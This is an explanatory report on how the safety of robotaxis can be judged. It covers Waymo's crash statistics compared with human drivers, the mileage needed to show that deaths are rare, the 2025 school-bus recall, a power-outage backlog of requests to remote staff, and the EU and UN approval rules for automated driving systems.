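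Two equally safe systems can also have different crash rates because they are driven on different roads. Suppose each system crashes once per 20 million highway miles and once per 4 million city miles. A company whose customers do 90% of their driving on highways would have 7 crashes per 100 million miles, while a company whose customers split their driving evenly between highways and cities would have 15.

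Robotaxi crash reports are also hard to compare with those for driver assistance, because robotaxi companies have to report minor crashes that makers of driver assistance systems don't. A supervising driver also prevents some crashes that a driverless car would have to avoid by itself. NHTSA warns that companies filed some past reports under the wrong type of system.

Trends within one company are easier to interpret, but the 2025 amendment complicates them too. Makers of driver assistance systems no longer have to report a crash solely because a vehicle needed towing, so a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rule rather than from better software. Lambert found that Tesla's monthly totals were still reaching new records in 2026, though this may mean only that people were using the systems more. To tell whether an update made the cars safer, a researcher would need the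 number of crashes and miles driven for each software version, but Tesla withholds the version in its reports and NHTSA doesn't routinely collect the miles.

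## Waymo's safety record and its school-bus recall

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, which other American robotaxi companies don't do. Outsiders can combine these figures with its crash reports to calculate a crash rate. A regulator who can't interpret the driving software might accept a low enough crash rate in place of an explanation of how the software works. Waymo's rate is very low, but it is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. It also didn't reveal a software fault that made the cars drive past stopped school buses in autumn 2025.

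### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates how many crashes, regardless of fault, human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

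| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Assuming the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 99%. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, at about 79% to 85%.

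Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where the cars operate. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the number of human injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

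Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

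Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed driverless crashes reported by several companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could contribute to this pattern, although Jang found no sign of it in the data.

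### Objections to the comparison

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use highways (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). This is a good reason not to compare Waymo with the national average, but Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and uses data from the same areas where Waymo drives. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because mileage data for human drivers are only available as annual averages.

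Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, which lowers the number of injuries because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of the more serious driverless crashes when the car had a passenger, but in only 14% when it was empty. These figures suggest that Waymo would have had about 56% more injury crashes if all its cars had carried passengers, which would cut its 82% reduction to about 72%. This is a rough estimate, since trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags opened also fell by 82%.

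Human drivers' cars are also older, on average, than Waymo's. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles such drivers cover.

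A 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion about crashes involving a death or serious injury, putting Waymo's rate at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that the ratio would be about 1 without a single crash in San Francisco. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo.

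### How many miles show that deaths are rare

Suppose deaths happen at a constant average rate of $r$ per mile, independently of one another. The probability that a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-rn}$. If $n$ is large enough to make this probability 5%, a fleet with a rate of $r$ or higher would have had at least one death 95% of the time. A record with no deaths therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below $r$. Solving for the distance gives

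$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is then

$$\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles.}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

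At its recent pace, Waymo passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. By January 2026 there had been two fatal crashes, according to Zipper, neither of which Waymo directly caused. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported. Each death increases the distance needed to pass the same test:

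| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

An analyst could leave out deaths that other drivers caused, but would then have to leave them out of the human rate too. The human rate is also uncertain because Kalra and Paddock's figure includes highways and motorcycles. If the rate on city streets were half as high, all the distances in the table would double.

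Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two deaths in about 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. With only two deaths, however, the true rate could be from about 0.15 to 4.6 times that average. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because when two ordinary cars collide and someone dies, the national figure counts one death against both cars' miles, while Waymo's figure includes only its own car's miles.

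Showing an improvement over human drivers takes far longer than showing that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Waymo drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years. A larger improvement could be shown sooner, and Koopman estimates that about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

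### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula also assumes that the same system drives all the miles. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), calls this "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because good results from last month's software can't rule out a dangerous fault in this month's.

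The software release behind the school-bus failures was in broad use for about eight weeks, while the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. If those 16 million miles were the only evidence and nobody had died, they would show only that the death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human average. Injury crashes would be more informative, because the release would have had about 60 at the human rate in Waymo's table, compared with about 11 at Waymo's usual rate. A release that crashed as often as people do would therefore be obvious within weeks, though its death rate would remain unknown for years.

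Some of the evidence from an earlier release still applies to a new one if the two have enough in common. Suppose the old version causes at most 1 death per 100 million miles. If tests could establish that the new version is at most twice as dangerous, it would cause at most 2 deaths over the same distance. Engineers might also argue that they changed only one function, so the miles driven by the old version remain good evidence about the rest. This argument is easier to defend for a modular system than for a single network, where retraining can change any behaviour.

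The record can also be used as evidence about the company rather than the software. If 60 releases had passed through the same development and testing process and none had proved seriously unsafe, an assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the releases the process approves are seriously unsafe. Waymo makes a similar argument when it says that its crash record validates its method for deciding when software is ready. It also defends pooling data from different releases, arguing that most of its miles are recent and that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' emergency brakes. The record is weaker evidence about the company if the company changes its process, its sensors or the basic design of its software.

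### Driving past stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other states, a driver must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

Waymo could trace this behaviour to a feature that makes its cars move out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, the feature had not caused the behaviour until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way. Because the change to one function made another dangerous,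 evidence from before the update was misleading even about the function that engineers hadn't changed.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued, but the company recognised the cause only later. Meanwhile, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, noting that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while investigating why the cars were passing buses more often.

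On October 30 Waymo's internal safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from November 5 to November 17. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which was largely a formality because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

School districts counted violations themselves, with help from cameras on the buses. By November 24, Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA emailed the company that day to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district said Waymo had refused, and at least five of the violations had happened after the company said it had fixed the problem. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations.

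### Violations after the fix

A case in Austin on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix, which stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, would not have helped because a person had told the car that the duty didn't apply. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

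On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The new investigation replaces an earlier one, which the agency closed (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)). NHTSA hasn't yet concluded that the fix was inadequate.

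The fix could have greatly reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If there had been 20 violations in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period and how often they failed to wait. It also needs to distinguish software errors from wrong answers given by remote staff, because the two need different remedies.

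Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but part of the period was summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act on it.

### How a good average hid the fault

None of these violations affected Waymo's crash rate, because none caused a crash. Even a collision might not have changed it noticeably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, illegally passes it 1% of the time and hits a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. This would add one injury per 500 million miles, or 0.002 per million, which would increase Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million by 0.3%.

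Human drivers also pass school buses. Five did so in the January incident, one after following the Waymo, and Waymo's safety board considered the rate of human violations before it decided on the recall. But a single update had given thousands of Waymo's cars the same fault, and parents have good reason to care about the risk at the bus stop even if the cars are safer than people elsewhere.

A regulator therefore needs separate measurements for situations where a failure would be especially serious or the law is especially clear, such as those involving school buses, railway crossings and emergency vehicles. Waymo noticed that its cars were passing more school buses before it knew why, and a company with a single opaque network could count the same events. Waymo then traced the failure to a particular feature, which helped it design a fix within weeks.

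### Waymo's own controls

Between updates and investigations, Waymo holds the main controls. It can release software in stages, restrict where and when the cars drive, have remote staff advise them, and withdraw the cars from service.

Staged release limits how many cars have a new fault, but rare faults often don't show up in a small first group. Suppose a fault causes one violation per million miles and 5% of the fleet receives the new version first. If the whole fleet drives 2 million miles a week, that group drives 100,000. The chance of seeing at least one violation in four weeks is only about 33%, or zero if schools are closed. The August release was broadly deployed almost four weeks after its release date, and the first known school-bus failure came after that deployment. Testing the new version on recordings of stopped school buses would have been much more efficient, but only if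 someone had thought to include them.

Limiting the operational design domain can reduce a risk before anyone knows its cause. Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars away from school routes for an hour or two each day, which would have reduced the risk. Waymo could object that passengers would then travel with human drivers, who have more injury crashes on average. That objection is reasonable for a long restriction over a wide area, but much weaker if the cars only avoid particular streets for a few weeks while engineers test a fix.

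Remote assistance means that a distant employee gives a driverless car information or advice. The car still controls its own steering and braking, and may not act on advice that conflicts with its own assessment. Under this definition, staff can identify a confusing object for the car but don't steer it through a junction. Zipper writes that Waymo's remote staff occasionally take the controls, which conflicts with the company's description. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about this "human babysitting". Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that the programme follows industry best practice.

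The January case shows that an employee's answer to a car's question can matter as much as a command. If the car needs only a "No" to drive past a bus, one employee's mistake can cause a violation. Waymo could let one employee tell a car to wait but require two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. The added delay would be acceptable at a bus stop but harmful if hundreds of cars needed help at once.

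### When hundreds of cars ask for help

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that social media videos showed cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

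A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If requests arrive at 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Some waiting cars will also block others, which can't move even after their own requests are answered.

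Human drivers decide for themselves how to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, so one hesitant driver doesn't stop drivers across the city. The same power cut affected hundreds of Waymo's cars, which all tended to send requests to the same group of people. This weakness doesn't show on an average day, because a few requests at a time cause no delay. Crash rates don't measure it well either, since a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

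In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, suggests that poor handling of the queue may have worsened the delays and that the cars may have rejected some of the advice. He also questions the cars' classification as Level 4. A Level 4 car should continue safely or bring itself to a safe stop without help. Smith argues that if a car instead pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 may be the better description.

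Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area. It instructed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A fleet can't be grounded just by switching off the software, because a car that stops wherever it is can become an obstacle. If an earthquake cut off mobile communications as well as power, the cars also couldn't request advice or receive the instruction to park.

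Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should reduce requests, though it also removes a human check from some crossings. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Regulators could test this without examining the neural network, by cutting the connection to a group of cars on closed streets with dark signals and checking whether each one finds a safe place to stop.

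## European and United Nations approval rules for driverless systems

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how national authorities in the European Union approve automated driving systems for vehicles that need no driver. Before a robotaxi carries passengers, the authority can check how it handles situations listed in the regulation, including connection problems and an absent remote operator. The authority assesses the company's safety argument, its working methods and the car's behaviour in tests, and then receives reports on the car's use on the road. The regulation does not require anyone to interpret a neural network.

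The regulation covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. This scheme exempts vehicles from certain other rules, but a company may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year under it across the EU. The limit still applies to robotaxis, although the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift it for valet parking.

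Suppose a company wants to run 200 robotaxis in Gothenburg. A single end-to-end network does the driving, and a runtime check can stop the car. The company applies to a national type-approval authority, which usually works with a technical service, a testing organisation that does much of the assessment. Even with approval, the company would have to follow Sweden's own rules on driverless traffic and local transport services.

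### The declared operating conditions

The company first declares the operational design domain, which might be a mapped area of the city at speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night, in rain but not snow. The car must recognise these limits itself. When it reaches one, it must warn the remote operator, if there is one, and perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest place it can find, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s².

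A narrow domain reduces what the company has to prove. If the domain excludes snow, the company does not have to show that the network can drive in it, but safety then depends on the car detecting that snow has begun to fall. The authority can test this by driving the car towards the edge of its domain, or by feeding it recorded or artificial snowfall, and checking whether it stops.

The authority must also confirm that the car doesn't block traffic by stopping too often. Testing one car can't confirm this for a whole fleet. If a snow shower crosses Gothenburg at rush hour, all 200 robotaxis may need somewhere to stop within a few minutes, much as Waymo's cars all sent requests for help during the San Francisco power cut. The authority could ask for a simulation of the whole fleet, but the regulation doesn't specifically require one.

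### The safety case

Next, the company explains why the system is safe. This explanation, called a "safety concept" in the regulation, works much like a safety case, which links claims to arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the robotaxis hit pedestrians no more often than human taxi drivers do. The argument might be that the network usually brakes in time and the runtime check catches most of its failures. The evidence could include track tests, simulated crossings and test drives with a safety driver on board. An assessor can challenge any of these links, for example by asking whether the check uses the same cameras as the network.

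Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020 that gives detailed guidance on such arguments. It lists topics that a safety case must address and mistakes that developers often make, but it doesn't set pass marks for driving. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show, after release, whether the argument's assumptions still hold. If the Gothenburg case assumes that the runtime check misses one dangerous path in 1,000, the company should keep measuring that rate on the road and revise the case if the assumption is wrong.

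The authority receives a short description of the system and a longer documentation package. A third set of documents, including the detailed hazard analysis, stays with the company, but the authority's assessors can inspect it there. This reduces the problem of trade secrecy without making the documents public. The assessors then spot-check whether the safety argument is logical and whether the company has built what it describes.

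Some of the required documents suit a modular system better than an end-to-end one. The company must list every input and describe how each one affects the car's behaviour, which is possible for a speed sensor but hardly possible for a camera with millions of pixels. It must also supply a diagram that shows perception and decision-making, but in an end-to-end system the same network may do both.

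Other requirements work well for an opaque network. The regulation defines a "unit" as the smallest part that the assessment treats as a single entity, so a whole network could be one unit. The authority has to check how the car reacts to a fault in any unit by simulating that unit's faulty output. In Gothenburg, assessors could replace the network's planned path with one that runs through a dummy pedestrian and see whether the runtime check stops the car.

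The safety case also needs a risk target. The regulation calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The company sets its own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this rate. If the 200 robotaxis drove 16 hours a day, that would take almost 26 years. The company therefore has to argue from tests, simulation and less serious events, and the authority has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

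The company must show that the system meets an overall target and that it doesn't increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. If those scenarios included stopped school buses, a good average wouldn't excuse a fault like the one that made Waymo's cars pass them.

### The audit of the company

The company also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to design, test, release and monitor its software. The certificate lasts up to three years. The company must have independent internal audits, for example every two years, and must make sure its suppliers follow suitable processes. If the authority finds major failings that the company doesn't fix immediately, the authority must withdraw the certificate, and the company may then lose its vehicle approval.

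An auditor in Gothenburg could pick one dangerous incident from the test drives and follow it through the company's records. The auditor can find out who noticed it and how soon, whether engineers added it to the test library, whether the next version of the network passed, and who agreed to release that version, even if nobody knows which weights caused the incident.

A well-run company can still produce a network with a dangerous fault, so the audit is only indirect evidence of the car's safety. Its value also depends on what the auditors know. The regulation requires them to know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and to understand how safety relates to cybersecurity, but it doesn't specifically require expertise in machine learning. An auditor without that expertise might accept a weak method for choosing training data because the paperwork is in order.

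### Scenario tests on track and road

The regulation sets minimum standards for common dangers. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian in clear view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before the impact. A robotaxi that approached the parked van at 40 km/h and hit the pedestrian at 20 km/h would meet this requirement. The company would still have to show that the robotaxi adds no risk compared with human driving in such scenarios, and a separate rule requires the car to anticipate hidden pedestrians.

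For vehicles and cyclists that cut in, the regulation gives the shortest time to collision at which the car must still avoid a crash. The published values follow from

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how much faster the robotaxi is travelling than the other road user, and $\beta$ is its braking deceleration, set at 6 m/s². The robotaxi has $\rho=0.1$ seconds to start braking and $\tau=0.3$ seconds to build up to full force. At a speed difference of 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the result is 1.18 seconds, or about 13 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, so the regulation assumes only 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in.

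| Speed difference | Gap from which a robotaxi must avoid the crash | Gap for a shuttle with standing passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
| 40 km/h | 13 m | 27 m |
| 60 km/h | 27 m | 61 m |

The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. An assessor can check it with a measuring system and a movable target, whatever software drives the car.

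The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests. In one track test, the vehicle ahead swerves away to reveal a stationary car. Tests on public roads cover junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and police officers directing traffic, where these fall within the car's operating domain. In another test, which checks for overcautious driving, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

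The authority chooses the speeds, positions and other details, which makes it harder for the company to prepare the network for a specific test. But the types of test are public, and a network could learn to recognise the standard dummies that test tracks use. Varying their clothing, shape and surroundings would make the results more convincing. Sample size also limits what the tests can show. If the car stops in all 60 staged crossings, the authority can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 5% of such crossings.

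The regulation also requires that after a collision the car aim to stop and reach a safe stationary state. It can't resume normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that it may. These rules wouldn't necessarily have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. Cruise's software was pulling the car over, which a company might count as part of reaching a safe state, and a self-check wouldn't have helped if the system hadn't detected the person underneath.

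### Checking the simulator

Approval can't rest on simulation alone, but simulation can cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The company has to document its simulator in a handbook that covers the assumptions behind it, the versions used, its known limits and how well it agrees with physical tests. Where the results are uncertain, the company may have to add a safety margin. The authority can also run its own physical tests to check the simulator.

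Suppose the robotaxi stops in 13.3 metres on the track and 12.8 metres in the simulator, and that over many such comparisons the simulator underestimates the stopping distance by up to 0.9 metres. The company then shouldn't count a simulated stop 0.5 metres short of a pedestrian as a success, because the real car might hit the pedestrian.

A simulator for testing an end-to-end network must reproduce images as accurately as it does brakes and tyres, because the network reacts to what the images show. If simulated glare looks slightly different from real glare, the network may brake in the simulator and not on the street. The regulation lists the moment braking begins as one possible measure for comparing simulation with reality. This measure is useful here because it tests the images and the network's response to them together. The company would need to make the comparison in rain and low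 sun as well as on a clear day.

### Reports from the road

After approval, the company must notify authorities without delay of any collision that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. Within a month, it must report some other problems, such as driving outside the declared domain or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. An annual report adds lesser problems and gives the totals per hour or per kilometre. These rates are an advantage over the American crash-reporting order, which doesn't require mileage. If the Gothenburg fleet doubled in size and had twice as many collisions, the authority could see that the rate hadn't changed.

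The car must also record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and messages to and from remote staff. Each entry includes the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. For an end-to-end network, the recorded reason may be no more than "collision risk". The regulation doesn't require the car to keep camera images. Without them, an investigator can't edit a pedestrian out of the recording and run the network again.

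### The United Nations rules of 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two automated driving texts with closely matching requirements. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries that use self-certification can also use.

The Global Technical Regulation entered the UN's registry on June 24, after the United States, China, the EU and nine other parties voted for it and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help it decide the American position and possible domestic action.

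The UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties to the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, though a country can opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a start date about a month after the June vote, which conflicts with the notice.

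Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN rules cover Level 3 systems as well as driverless vehicles. The rules require audited safety management, a safety case, data storage and monitoring after release. Governments also amended about 90 existing regulations so they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

The UN rules leave more to judgement than the EU regulation does. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a technology that changes quickly, and a company can't satisfy the rules just by training its network to pass a fixed list of tests. But an inexperienced authority has fewer firm numbers to rely on when a company presents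 a polished argument.

A weak assessment could also affect other countries, because parties to the agreement recognise each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval from abroad would also have to meet the draft's competence requirements. The British representative replied that the requirements apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Experts were still drafting common guidance for companies and authorities, with a new version due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

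The meaning of "other road user" is unsettled. In May, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed that it should include animals. Other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later meeting. The draft already describes how animals may behave on the road in as much detail as it does for pedestrians and cyclists.

### As safe as a careful driver

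Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than a comparison with all human drivers, who include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because mileage data on careful drivers is lacking. The EU regulation uses manually driven vehicles in general as the benchmark, but instructs companies to consider data on careful driving where available.

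A British proposal for the guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let companies explain how they apply the standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess whether it behaves as a careful driver would.

The choice of reference driver can change the result. Suppose a company's reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². This driver approaches the parked van at 40 km/h, the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car hits her at about 28 km/h. A robotaxi that reacts in 0.8 seconds and brakes equally hard hits her at about 18 km/h, so it beats the reference driver. But a careful person might have slowed to 30 km/h because the van could hide someone. With the same one-second reaction and braking, that driver stops after 12.7 metres and doesn't hit her.

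A reference driver who only reacts to danger leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. An authority should ask how fast the reference driver approaches the danger, as well as how quickly they brake.

### When a retrained network needs fresh approval

The EU regulation relies on UN Regulation 156 to control software updates, which requires a maker to have a certified process for managing them. Before each release, the maker must determine whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. It must also keep track of which vehicles receive the update. An identification number links the software to its approval. If an update affects the approved characteristics, the maker must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval, with or without new tests, or require a new approval.

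This works well when engineers can say what they have changed. The EU regulation requires a new software identification when an update alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". For the Gothenburg robotaxis, some cases are much clearer than others:

| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A new layout for the passengers' entertainment screen | No new approval; the company records the update |
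| A camera in a different position | The company notifies the authority, which assesses the change |
| Permission to drive in snow | The authority assesses the wider domain, probably with new tests |
| The network retrained on three more months of driving, with the same declared domain | Unclear |

In the last case, every weight may change while the description of the system stays the same. The company could say that the function is still to drive in Gothenburg without snow, and the authority could reply that a different network now performs it. Waymo's school-bus fault was a side effect of a change to another function, which shows why the company's intentions are a poor guide to what a change will affect.

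Judging an update by its measured behaviour would be safer. The company could run the old and new networks through the same 50,000 simulated scenarios and give the authority every case in which the new one brakes later or passes closer to someone. If there were 90 such cases and most involved cyclists, the authority could ask for new track tests with cyclists. If the two networks behaved almost identically, the authority could let the update go ahead.

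Requiring full approval after every retraining would also have a drawback, because it would delay urgent fixes. Waymo installed its first fix for the school-bus fault within weeks, and waiting several months for approval would have left the faulty version on the road. A sensible rule would allow urgent fixes after a quick review and require a fuller review later. The UN's expert group could still propose such a rule, since it has three more years to work on the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

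A network that kept learning while it drove would be even harder to approve, because it would soon differ from the approved version. The EU regulation doesn't ban such networks, but it requires the company to document how they process their data.

### The AI Act and the United Kingdom's law

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" AI, including some AI used as a safety component of a product. Most of these duties don't apply directly to road vehicles, which remain under type-approval law. The Commission must, however, take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Gothenburg company therefore doesn't need separate approval for its network under the AI Act.

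The effect on future rules depends partly on what counts as a safety component. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* summarises an article by David Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who argue that automated vehicles blur the line between operational and safety components. In a modular car, it is debatable whether the lane-change planner is a safety component. But in an end-to-end car, the same network changes lanes and brakes for pedestrians, so it is hard to see how any part of it could be exempt. The biggest addition to the rules might concern training data. The AI Act sets quality requirements for this data, while Regulation 2022/1426 covers the data used for the simulator at length but includes almost nothing on the data used to train the driving system.

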